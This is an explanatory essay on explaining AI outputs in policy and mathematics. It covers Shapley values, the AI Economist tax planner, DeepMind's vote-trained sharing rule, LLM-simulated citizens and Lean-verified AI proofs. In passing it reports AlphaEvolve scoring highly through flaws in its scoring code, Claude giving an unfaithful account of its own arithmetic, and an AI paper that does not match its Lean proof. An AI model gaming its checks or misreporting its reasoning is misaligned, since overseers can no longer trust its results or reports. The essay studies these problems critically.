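Central banks have to explain their forecasts to the public, so they have looked for ways to interpret machine-learning models. In *Forecasting UK inflation bottom up* (2021), Bank of England researchers forecast inflation up to a year ahead from the prices of many individual goods and services, using a range of statistical and machine-learning methods. To explain a forecast, they divided it among its inputs using Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide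 a group's winnings among its members. They then added up the values for related items to show how much each broad category of spending contributed to the forecast.

In an invented example of the calculation, a model forecasts inflation using only energy prices and wages. With neither input, it forecasts the average rate, 2%.

| What the model knows | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0% |
| Energy prices only | 3.0% |
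| Wages only | 2.5% |
| Both | 4.5% |

Energy adds 1.0 point if it enters the model first and 2.0 points if it enters after wages. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 1.5 points. Wages add 0.5 points if they enter first and 1.5 if they enter second, so their Shapley value is 1.0. The two values add up to the 2.5-point difference between the average of 2% and the forecast of 4.5%.

With more inputs, the Shapley value of input i is its average contribution over every possible order:

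φᵢ = average of [v(earlier inputs and i) − v(earlier inputs)],

where v is the model's forecast when it knows only the inputs listed. Twenty inputs have more than two quintillion possible orders, so for complex models, programs usually estimate the average from a sample. They also need a way to hide an input from a model that expects all of them. A common method is to fill the gap with values from other months, which can create combinations that never occur, such as soaring petrol prices alongside cheap crude oil.

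Like the rationales that Wong and colleagues found for antibiotics, Shapley values come from the model's own outputs, so they avoid the problem of relying on a separate, simpler model that works differently. But they do not describe the calculation inside the model, and they are easy to misread. In the example, energy has a Shapley value of 1.5 points, but hiding energy prices from the model would lower the forecast by 2.0 points, from 4.5% to 2.5%. When two inputs nearly always move together, the credit may be split between them in a way that gives little information about either.

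The Shapley value for energy does not support the conclusion that a cap on energy prices would cut inflation by 1.5 points, though a finance minister might draw it. Energy prices may have risen because demand was strong throughout the economy, in which case other prices would keep rising under the cap. Households might use the money they saved to buy more of other goods, and workers might change their wage demands once they expected the cap to last. The model was trained on data from years in which energy prices moved without a cap, and its Shapley values describe how it uses those prices to forecast. Shapley values for the pneumonia model would correctly show that a history of asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk.

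## Tax and redistribution rules designed by AI

Past data cannot show how people would respond to a policy nobody has tried. One alternative is to simulate people, let them adapt, and have an AI system search for the policy that gives the best results. Two research projects did this, one for income tax and one for sharing the returns on a joint investment. Each then tested its rule on people playing for real money.

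### Workers and a planner that learn together

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, built a small simulated economy at the software company Salesforce. Four workers move around a map, collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. More skilled workers earn more coins per house. Each run lasts ten tax periods. In each period, a separate network, the planner, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, which the researchers copied from the 2018 US federal income tax. The simulation then collects the tax and divides it equally among the workers. The planner can observe what workers own and earn but not how skilled they are.

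The system has two learning loops. In the inner loop, each worker learns by trial and error to increase its own utility. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, the peer-reviewed version, define utility as

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L,

where C is the worker's coins after tax, L is the labour it has done, and η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. In the outer loop, the planner learns to set tax rates that increase

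equality × productivity.

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is one minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, so it is 0 when one worker owns everything and 1 when all workers own the same amount.

The workers and the planner learn at the same time. If the workers' behaviour were fixed, the planner could raise taxes without learning that people then work less. But simultaneous learning is unstable, because each side keeps changing the other's problem. The researchers therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then introduced taxes with a maximum rate that rose gradually from 10% to 100%.

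People chose the planner's objective, which reflects a judgment about what matters. It multiplies the coins produced by a measure of equality. Suppose one tax system produces 1,000 coins with an equality of 0.5, and another produces 800 coins with an equality of 0.7. The first scores 500 and the second 560, so the planner would select the second. The objective leaves out labour, so reducing workers' effort does not in itself raise the score. A government that cared about leisure, or mainly about its poorest citizens, would need a different objective and might get different taxes.

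### How the AI's taxes compared with a formula

The main competitor was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best tax rate on an extra coin earned at income z as

τ(z) = (1 − G) / (1 − G + α × e).

G is the average value the government places on an extra coin for people earning more than z, relative to its value for the average person. α measures how many people earn about z compared with how many earn more. The elasticity e measures how strongly people's incomes respond to changes in the share they keep. If G is 0.4, α is 2 and e is 0.5, the rate is 0.6/(0.6 + 1), or 37.5%.

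A finance minister could defend this rate in public because every term in its formula stands for something people can measure or argue about. Someone who thinks high earners would cut back their work more sharply can enter a larger e and see the rate fall. The planner's network produces rates without any such terms.

In the simulation, the planner's taxes scored 16% higher than the Saez schedule on equality multiplied by productivity. Compared with no taxes, they raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. The planner's schedule was oddly shaped, with a higher top rate than either the Saez or US schedule, lower rates for fairly high incomes, and a mixture of higher and lower rates further down.

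Zheng and colleagues could investigate the schedule's effects because the simulation recorded everything the workers did. Under Saez's taxes, the less skilled workers gathered fewer materials, so the most skilled worker spent time gathering its own and earned less from building. Under the planner's taxes, the most skilled worker bought more materials from the others, which raised production and spread money more widely. This explains why the policy had these effects in the simulation, but not why the network produced those particular rates.

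The workers also discovered a way to avoid tax that nobody had programmed. When rates fall as income rises, a worker can pay less by earning a lot in one period and little in the next. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins and 20% above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 80 in tax, while one who earns nothing and then 200 pays 60. The planner's taxes performed well despite this behaviour.

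The 2022 version reports smaller margins over Saez in its four-worker example: 12% on equality times productivity, and 8% on a sum of the workers' utilities that gives more weight to the poor. In a much simpler economy, where economists can prove that Saez's formula is optimal, the planner found the same answer. This is good evidence that the method can find optimal taxes when they are known, but weaker evidence that it finds them in the complicated economy, where nobody knows the best answer.

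Zheng and colleagues also claim that their method avoids the Lucas critique because the simulated workers adapt to each policy. That is true only for responses the simulation allows. The workers could shift income between periods, but they could not hide it or move abroad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says more generally that the ranking of the AI's taxes above Saez's depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people not responding in ways outside the model.

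When Salesforce announced the 2022 paper, it called the results a solid indication that AI-designed policies "are more effective than traditional economic methods". But the paper warns that its conclusions from the simulated economy are not meant for the real world. A companion paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), applied the method to a simulated pandemic and used simpler policies whose responses people could interpret. It too describes the work as a proof of concept and does not endorse using the policies.

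### The tax test with people

The researchers then recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to play in groups of four under different tax systems. The players earned real money according to their utility in the game. Trading had helped the planner's taxes do well in the simulation, but the players could not trade because the researchers had found no trading interface that was easy enough to use.

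The AI's taxes also differed from those in the simulation, where the planner had changed its rates from one period to the next. The human players faced a fixed schedule that the researchers called the "Camelback". They chose it from the AI schedules that had done at least as well as the competing tax systems in simulation, and divided its income thresholds by three because people earned less than the simulated workers.

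On equality times productivity, the Camelback schedule did about as well as Saez's taxes and significantly better than no taxes. It also beat all its competitors on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players. This is a respectable result for a schedule that nobody had adjusted to people's behaviour. The 16% advantage did not reappear, but the experiment could not really test it because both the economy and the taxes had changed.

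People also did things the simulated workers had not learned to do, such as trapping one another in corners and blocking access to wood and stone. The researchers excluded 14 of the 125 games because their total production was very low, mostly to remove games with connection problems or inactive players. But production was one of the outcomes they were measuring, so this rule could also have removed games in which a tax system worked badly.

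### A sharing rule trained on votes

Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network to win votes, which left part of the choice of objective to the voters. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used an investment game with four players and ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players decide how many coins to put into a shared fund and keep the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players.

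A player who contributes 10 coins adds 16 to the fund, but gets back only 4 of those 16 if the rule divides the fund equally. The group earns the most when everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own coins. Contributions under equal division fell over time, as they had in many earlier experiments.

The researchers compared three familiar rules. Suppose the richest player contributes 5 of 10 coins, and the others each contribute all 4 of theirs. The 17 coins grow to 27.2, and the rules divide them as follows.

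| How the rule divides the fund | Richest player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the share of their own coins that players contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The third rule rewards sacrifice and takes a poor start into account, but the richest player in this example loses money by contributing, putting in 5 coins and getting back 3.9. In the experiments, poorer players increased their contributions under this rule but richer players did not, which left less money to share.

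To search for a better rule, the researchers first trained networks to imitate people's choices in earlier games, using data from about 4,000 participants. These virtual players voted mostly for whichever rule had paid them more relative to their starting coins. The researchers then trained another network, the designer, to divide the fund in ways that won the virtual players' votes. It was tested against the third rule in the table, which had beaten all the other simple formulas in simulated elections.

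Finally, new groups of people played under the AI's rule and a competing rule, then voted on which one to use for further paid rounds. The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal division, 60.8% against division by contribution and 54.5% against the third rule.

Koster and colleagues also trained a designer on simulated players who learned to maximise their own returns. When players started with unequal amounts, this designer gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less to share. Although favouring the poorer players had seemed likely to win votes, the rule trained on imitations of real people beat this one with 57.2% of the vote.

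In another comparison, 61 people who had played the game before replaced the AI as referees, earning £2 for every vote they won. Players preferred the AI's rule in 63.3% of the votes. The human referees tended to give poorer players too little reward for contributing generously. These referees had practised on only a few games, whereas the network had trained on more than five million.

### How the researchers worked out what the rule did

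A neural network designed the rule, but its creators could describe the rule because they had limited the network's inputs. The network received only the players' starting coins and their contributions in the current round, and it had no memory of earlier rounds, so it always responded the same way to a given set of contributions. The researchers could feed it every combination of contributions, record how it divided the fund, and plot the results on a two-dimensional chart.

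The charts showed that the rule broadly followed the third rule in the table, paying players according to the share of their own coins they put in. But it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. It therefore helped people who started with little and punished those who tried to benefit from other people's contributions while giving little themselves.

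Like the rationales for the antibiotic scores, this explanation comes from testing the network. The charts average the three poorer players, so they don't show how the rule treats differences among them. The researchers think people liked the rule because they want free riders punished. The votes fit that explanation, but no experiment removed only the punishment.

Koster and colleagues deliberately gave the network no memory of earlier rounds, partly to keep its rule understandable. This might have lost the rule some votes, because a rule with memory could reward players for past generosity. The AI's rule still beat human referees who could remember earlier rounds, so the restriction was evidently acceptable in this small game. But a tax system that depends on thousands of facts would be too complex to show on a chart.

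The players' impressions of the rule were less reliable. Asked which rule was more transparent or predictable, they tended to choose the AI's over equal division, although equal division is about as predictable as a rule can be. The researchers call this result perhaps incongruous. People may have used "transparent" to mean something closer to "good", so high transparency ratings in a survey may be weak evidence that voters understand a policy.

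Votes are also an imperfect measure of whether a policy is good. Players voted mostly for the rule that paid them more, and three poorer players can outvote one rich one. The researchers acknowledge that a majority could exploit a minority, and suggest adding protections for the minority to the AI's objective. They present the method as a way to develop proposals, with people deciding whether to adopt them.

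The data and the code for the figures are public, according to the University of Exeter's record of the journal version, *Human-centred mechanism design with democratic AI* (2022). The journal also issued a *Publisher Correction* (2022), a label Nature's journals use for errors made by the publisher. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti et al., 2025) discusses the same combination of neural networks and trial-and-error learning as a general approach to designing prices, taxes and voting systems.

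### Do simulated citizens behave like real ones?

Both projects depended on simulated people. We can check the simulation unusually directly for the investment game, because Koster and colleagues published the votes they expected from their virtual players alongside real players' votes. The table shows the AI rule's share of the vote against its strongest competitor.

| Coins given to each of the three other players | Virtual players | Real players |
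|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

The virtual players predicted a narrow win for the AI's rule every time. Real players voted for it by a large margin when everyone started equal, but most voted against it when inequality was greatest. Some of that variation is chance, and the combined result for the two most unequal conditions was not clearly different from a tie. But the virtual players were trained on data from thousands of people playing almost exactly the same game, and far less data is available for simulating how a whole country would react to a new tax.

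Newer projects use language models as the simulated citizens. *LLM Economist* (2025), by Seth Karten and colleagues, assigns language models incomes and backgrounds based on US census statistics and has them decide how much to work. Another language model proposes tax schedules and revises them based on the results. Unlike the networks in the earlier project, these models can produce written reasons for working less or for raising a tax. As with other explanations that language models give of their own behavior, those reasons may not be what led to the decision.

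The evidence on how well such models match people is mixed. In late 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford reported giving a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The model predicted each person's answers to a standard social survey about 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. In 2025, a large set of experiments led by researchers at Columbia tested "digital twins" built from people's answers to hundreds of questions. The twins' answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the people they represented, and varied less.

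The two results are compatible. Survey answers about politics or religion are fairly stable, and an interview reveals a lot about them, but policymakers usually need to predict behaviour in a situation that does not yet exist. Too little variation among simulated citizens would be a particular problem for such predictions, because the effects of a tax can depend on the few people who respond in unusual ways, such as by finding a new way to avoid it.

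### Governments that draft with AI

No government appears to have adopted a tax system from either experiment. Governments have started to use language models for more ordinary work on laws and policies, and some disclose more about this use than others.

In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced an office that would use AI to track the effects of its laws and suggest changes. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an aviation rule that was still unpublished. The UK government has a narrower tool, Consult, which sorts the public's responses to policy consultations into themes but leaves people to decide the policy. When the Scottish Government used it in 2025 for a consultation on cosmetic procedures, officials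 compared its results with their own and the government published an evaluation.

In 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review by the consulting firm Deloitte of the system that penalises welfare recipients for not meeting their obligations. A university researcher noticed that the review cited works that did not exist. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model, and refunded part of its fee. The department said that the recommendations had not changed. They may well be sound, but readers had reason to ask how much the references had contributed if removing some of them left the recommendations unchanged.

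People can easily suspect AI authorship of a policy without good evidence. In April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs on most countries, commentators noticed that several chatbots produced a calculation similar to the government's when asked how to set tariffs. The resemblance does not show that officials used a chatbot, because they could have arrived at the same simple idea on their own.

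The US government published its formula, which was more useful than knowing who or what had suggested it. The formula divided the country's trade deficit with each partner by its imports from that partner, then divided the result by 4 and by 0.25, which cancel out. The 0.25 was meant to represent how much of a tariff is passed on in import prices. Economists at the American Enterprise Institute argued that the research the government cited supported a figure of about 0.945, which would cut the calculated tariffs to just over a quarter of their size. They could make this criticism because every part of the formula had a stated meaning, as in Saez's formula, whereas a list of rates from a neural network would have given them no such parts to check.

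### Policies compared with drugs

Regulators approve drugs that nobody can explain because trials provide other evidence that they work. Policies often lack that evidence. A government can rarely assign tax systems to people at random, and when it can, it often has to assign whole towns or regions. People in the same town share employers, schools and local events, so adding more of them provides less information than it seems to. If each of n people lives in a town with m participants, and people in the same town have a correlation of ρ in the outcome, the trial is about as informative as one with

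n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent people. With 20 towns of 10,000 people each and a correlation of only 0.01, the 200,000 participants provide about as much information as 1,980 independent ones.

Policies can also take longer than drugs to show their effects. A change to school funding may affect pupils' earnings twenty years later, when many other things will also have changed. Undoing a policy can be harder than stopping a drug, because people buy houses, choose careers and start companies on the assumption that a tax rule will last, and those who benefit from it will resist its removal. Citizens also cannot opt out of an unexplained tax in the way that a patient can refuse an unexplained drug.

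These differences are smaller for some policies because governments can test them in pilots, and some have done this well. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid a basic income to 2,000 randomly selected unemployed people and compared them with others who stayed on ordinary benefits. Recipients could not opt out, which made the comparison more reliable but meant they took part without giving consent. The experiment also could not show the effect of paying everyone in Finland permanently, which might change wages, prices, taxes and people's expectations. A good pilot can rule out some bad policies before they affect the whole country, but it can leave important effects unmeasured.

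Policies written by people are often poorly understood too. Economists have studied minimum wages for decades and still disagree about whether they eliminate jobs and, if so, how many. Members of a parliament may vote for the same law for incompatible reasons, so there may be no single correct account of why it passed. It would be unreasonable to demand a complete explanation of an AI's tax schedule while accepting schedules written by people that nobody fully understands.

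People who write a policy can usually say what they were trying to achieve and which consequences they considered, and opponents can question them about it. The AI tax planner's calculations covered only equality, productivity and the few activities in its game. If it had recommended a real tax that destroyed charities, nobody could have assumed that this harm had been weighed against the tax's benefits, because the game did not include charities.

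### Are citizens owed reasons?

Many political philosophers think good results are not enough to justify a policy, because governments force people to obey and so owe them reasons. John Rawls argued that when citizens use political power over basic questions, they should be able to justify it with reasons that others could reasonably accept. "The network scored this tax highest" is not such a reason, because it gives people who disagree nothing to assess. They would need to know what the score measured, why that was the right thing to measure, and why the tax could be expected to raise it in their country.

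In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) accept that science and policy depend on people giving and assessing reasons, but argue that these reasons don't have to describe what happened inside the model, since human scientists cannot reliably report their own thought processes either. They argue that explanations are useful because they let other people evaluate a claim, find points of disagreement and build on it.

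They suggest having groups of AI systems with different training data and designs criticise one another's proposals. One system might identify an assumption that another had left unstated. The record of the debate would then serve as the explanation for the final recommendation. They doubt that a single model told to argue with itself would be enough, because its criticisms would have the same blind spots as its proposals.

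Their argument works well when the thing to be explained is a policy's effect. If one model generates a tax proposal and another generates the objection that workers could avoid the tax by shifting income between years, legislators can examine that objection without knowing how either model produced its text. The group of models could even supply arguments for a tax schedule from a network that outputs no explanation, like the tax planner.

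When AI systems debate a proposal, the arguments that survive are those the systems accept, and systems trained on similar text may accept the same mistakes. Kyle Swanson complained that the agents in Stanford's Virtual Lab were "too agreeable", which suggests that AI agents do not criticise each other vigorously by default. A drug hypothesis that survives a debate can be tested in a laboratory, but when a policy's effects will not appear for twenty years, the debate may be most of the evidence available.

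Singer and Garzino Demo's argument leaves out citizens' interest in knowing the real reasons for a policy. In 2019, the US Supreme Court blocked the government from adding a citizenship question to the census. The government had said it needed the data to protect voting rights, but the court concluded that this explanation was contrived. Colleagues could have debated the stated reason perfectly well, but citizens also had an interest in whether it was true, because a government that hides its aims escapes judgment on them. Similarly, if a model favoured a tax because its training data came mostly from the people who would benefit, a debate that never mentioned this would leave out something voters should know.

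### What the law requires

Legal rights to an explanation mostly concern decisions about individuals. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It also entitles the people affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

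Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a related right to people seriously affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems. They can ask for an explanation of the main elements of the decision and the role the AI played in it. Neither law gives citizens a general right to learn why a parliament adopted a policy that AI helped design.

Other laws do require reasons for general rules, but they place the duty on the institution that makes the rule. EU treaties require the Union's legal acts to state their reasons. In the United States, federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed regulation, consider the public's comments and explain the final version, and courts can strike down a regulation that is "arbitrary or capricious". An agency would probably lose if its only defense of a rule was that an AI had recommended it. If it gave good reasons and evidence of its own, it could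 generally defend the rule without explaining how the AI had arrived at it. Congress does not have to give such reasons for the laws it passes, including tax laws.

The individual rights would reveal little about a tax schedule. If a parliament adopted the Camelback rates, a taxpayer who asked about her bill could get a complete and faithful explanation that the tax office multiplied her income in each bracket by the rate for that bracket and added up the results. She could check every step and still not know why people earning 100 coins should face a higher rate than people earning 200.

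## Mathematical results that are checked but not understood

A computer can sometimes confirm that a mathematical statement is true even when nobody understands why, because the statement's truth depends only on its definitions. A tax schedule can't be checked this way, because its success depends on how millions of people respond to it. AI systems have recently produced many mathematical results that can be checked without being understood. One of the simplest is a faster way to multiply grids of numbers.

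### Forty-eight multiplications

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs by trial and error, had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. A 4×4 matrix is a grid of 16 numbers. The method taught in school needs 64 multiplications, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is the sum of four products, each multiplying a number from a row of the first matrix by the matching number from a column of the second.

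Adding before multiplying can reduce the number of multiplications. For example, ab + ac takes two, but a(b + c) takes one. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen used a much less obvious version of this trick to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. One of his seven products is (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), where a₁₁ and a₂₂ are the top left and bottom right entries of the first matrix, and b₁₁ and b₂₂ are the same entries of the second. A 4×4 matrix is also a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so two 4×4 matrices can be multiplied by using Strassen's method on the grids, and again for each product of two blocks, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

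Because these methods can be nested, saving even one multiplication is useful. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices takes about 1.07 billion multiplications by the school method, 282 million by Strassen's and 255 million by the new one. A method that Abraham Waksman published in 1970 needs only 46 multiplications for 4×4 matrices of numbers, but it can't be nested because it relies on ab equalling ba, which isn't generally true when a and b are matrices.

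AlphaEvolve found the 48 products indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such methods. It started with an ordinary program that adjusts numbers step by step, much as training adjusts a network. Google's Gemini language models proposed changes to the code. AlphaEvolve ran each new version and scored it on the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached them from different random starting points. The best versions served as examples for the next proposals. The program that found the new method had accumulated 15 rounds of changes, including changes to how it chose its starting numbers and measured its errors.

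Nobody needs to know this history to check the answer. Each of the 48 products multiplies a weighted sum of the first matrix's entries by a weighted sum of the second's. Call these weights uᵣ(i) and vᵣ(j) for product r, and let wᵣ(k) be the weight of that product in entry k of the answer. The method is correct if

Σ uᵣ(i) × vᵣ(j) × wᵣ(k) = T(i, j, k)

for all values of i, j and k from 1 to 16. The sum runs over the 48 products, and T(i, j, k) is 1 if the school method multiplies entries i and j as part of entry k, and 0 otherwise. This gives 16³ = 4,096 equations. The search produces approximate decimals, so the evaluation rounds them to whole numbers or halves, and a computer can then test every equation exactly in a moment.

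The check has to be exact because a search will find wrong answers that pass a loose one. Later in 2025, Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that it sometimes earned high scores through flaws in the scoring code, such as too generous a tolerance for approximate answers.

The equations prove that the method works, but they don't show why 48 products are enough or whether 47 would be. About a month after the announcement, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic used a standard way of transforming one correct multiplication method into another to remove the imaginary numbers from the weights. Their version works in any number system that allows division by 2, so complex numbers are not essential to the method, but the number 48 remains unexplained.

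### What a Lean proof guarantees

Most theorems make claims about infinitely many cases, so they need a proof and can't be verified by checking a finite list of equations. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families, which can each include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

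*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Outsiders cannot test that claim without the model, but they can check the proofs, because a proof's validity does not depend on how it was found.

About 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, a programming language, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. That is about 156 results if each family has one main result. In Lean, a person or an AI writes definitions, a statement and a proof. A large program translates these into basic logical steps, and a much smaller one, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the ones before. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can confirm that a company's accounts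 add up without knowing anything about its business.

Lean's kernel does not check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. For example, when Lean subtracts a natural number from a smaller one, the answer is 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. Lean would accept a proof that n − m = 0 for some m greater than n, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. A statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. Any claim about "every even prime number greater than 2" has a valid proof, because there are no such numbers. These mistakes are easy to spot in one line, but harder to spot in hundreds of lines of unfamiliar definitions.

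OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. The day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, leaving 719, and revised fourteen others. It had consulted an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to publish the work, but the group stressed that its involvement did not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. No independent group appears to have reviewed the whole collection since.

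OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also promised better explanations and citations in future releases. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that many mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in London in late October criticised AI companies for publishing papers that people could hardly follow.

### A paper that does not match its proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) had announced an even more prominent result in September, with both a readable paper and a Lean proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether an idealised three-dimensional fluid that starts smooth always stays smooth. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

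According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, about 10,000 AI agents produced the proof. It describes a fluid that starts at rest and, pushed by an outside force, reaches infinite speed in a finite time. The institute's official statement of the problem allows such a force, but the proof does not settle whether a fluid could reach infinite speed without one.

On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean proof did not match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, but by a different argument. OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs.

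If so, the computer's check supports only the proof in the code. A mathematician might still learn a valid argument from the paper, but would have to check it separately. The paper would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation of the Lean proof, like Claude's description of carrying the 1 when it had added the numbers another way.

In late November, the result had still not been formally accepted. The Clay institute had said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

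On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can break down without any outside force. They had not yet released numerical data needed to check a key step, so nobody else could fully verify the claim.

### A proof too long to read

On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. It holds that every input for which the function returns zero lies on a single line, apart from a known series of exceptions. If so, the number of primes below any given value stays as close as possible to a standard estimate.

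Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. He says the work with Claude also produced more than 250,000 pages of text, which he has not released. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using four criteria that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published the week before.

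| What people need to check | What they did for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is the right one | Used the version already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had vetted |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| It proves that exact statement | Two programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| The proof is valid and does not exploit a fault in Lean | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, examined the exported proof |

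In September, the security company Trail of Bits had shown why the last check was needed. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a bug it found that made Lean mark a bogus proof of that theorem as checked. Lean's developers have since fixed it. Using several checkers helps because they are unlikely to share the same bug, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Two of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof also come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

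Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. Alpöge admits he does not yet understand all the arguments in the proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understands it yet.

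The proof is already useful without being understood, because many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis and mathematicians can now rely on them. But most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and hoped a proof would contain ideas they could use elsewhere. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains such ideas. Mathematicians are also studying a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If correct, it may be more useful for learning why the hypothesis is true.

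People had to do more of the checking in another recent case. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. The Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state in Mathlib, but here somebody first had to define in Lean what such a foundation would be. Five outside physicists checked whether the formalisation of about a million lines matched the problem, and accepted it in November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page proof.

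### Do people need to understand the results?

Careful human reading does not guarantee that a proof is correct either. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was only "99%" sure the proof was right. Hales then led a project to check it by computer, which took until 2014, as Xataka recounts.

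Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, accept the value of such checks but propose keeping separate track of what people understand. They call a finding "verified" if someone has confirmed it by a method that scientists accept, such as replication or a formal proof. It is "understood" only if people can also explain it, defend it and challenge it. They suggest four rules:

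- A paper reporting a result found by AI should state whether any human can explain why it holds.
- A paper that relies on a result nobody understands should say so.
- Funders and universities should pay for and reward work that explains verified results.
- Researchers should start with results that many others depend on, that affect decisions about what science is for, or whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse.

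Under the second rule, a paper that uses Alpöge's theorem would no longer have to call the Riemann hypothesis an assumption, but it would have to say that nobody yet understands the proof.

Heidari and Mohseni compare recent AI proofs with the 1970s proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. A computer checked more cases for that proof than anyone could read, but people had designed the overall strategy and understood both it and the program. An AI's proof may have no strategy that any human understands.

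One of their main arguments is that understanding lets people notice and correct failures. This argument is strong in medicine but weaker for a theorem that several independent programs have checked, because there is probably no failure to correct. Their better arguments for pure mathematics are that understanding is valuable for its own sake and that it lets people extend a proof's methods to new problems without the machine.

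The computer scientist Emmanuel Jeannot is more worried about theories of the physical world. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) warns that AI could produce theories that predict experiments very accurately but that no human can understand. He compares them to the moves of chess programs, which players trust because the programs win, even when grandmasters cannot explain the moves. Scientists would struggle to tell where such a theory stops working, and might need AI to explain theories as well as create them.

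In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) imagine AI systems making discoveries with new kinds of mathematics that they can communicate to one another but cannot explain to people, in which case "attempts at human understanding might just slow down progress". They call this a "provocative possibility" but do not recommend giving up on explanations. They argue that physics still needs explicit theories that people can test and prove wrong, and that models which predict without explaining are harder to supervise.

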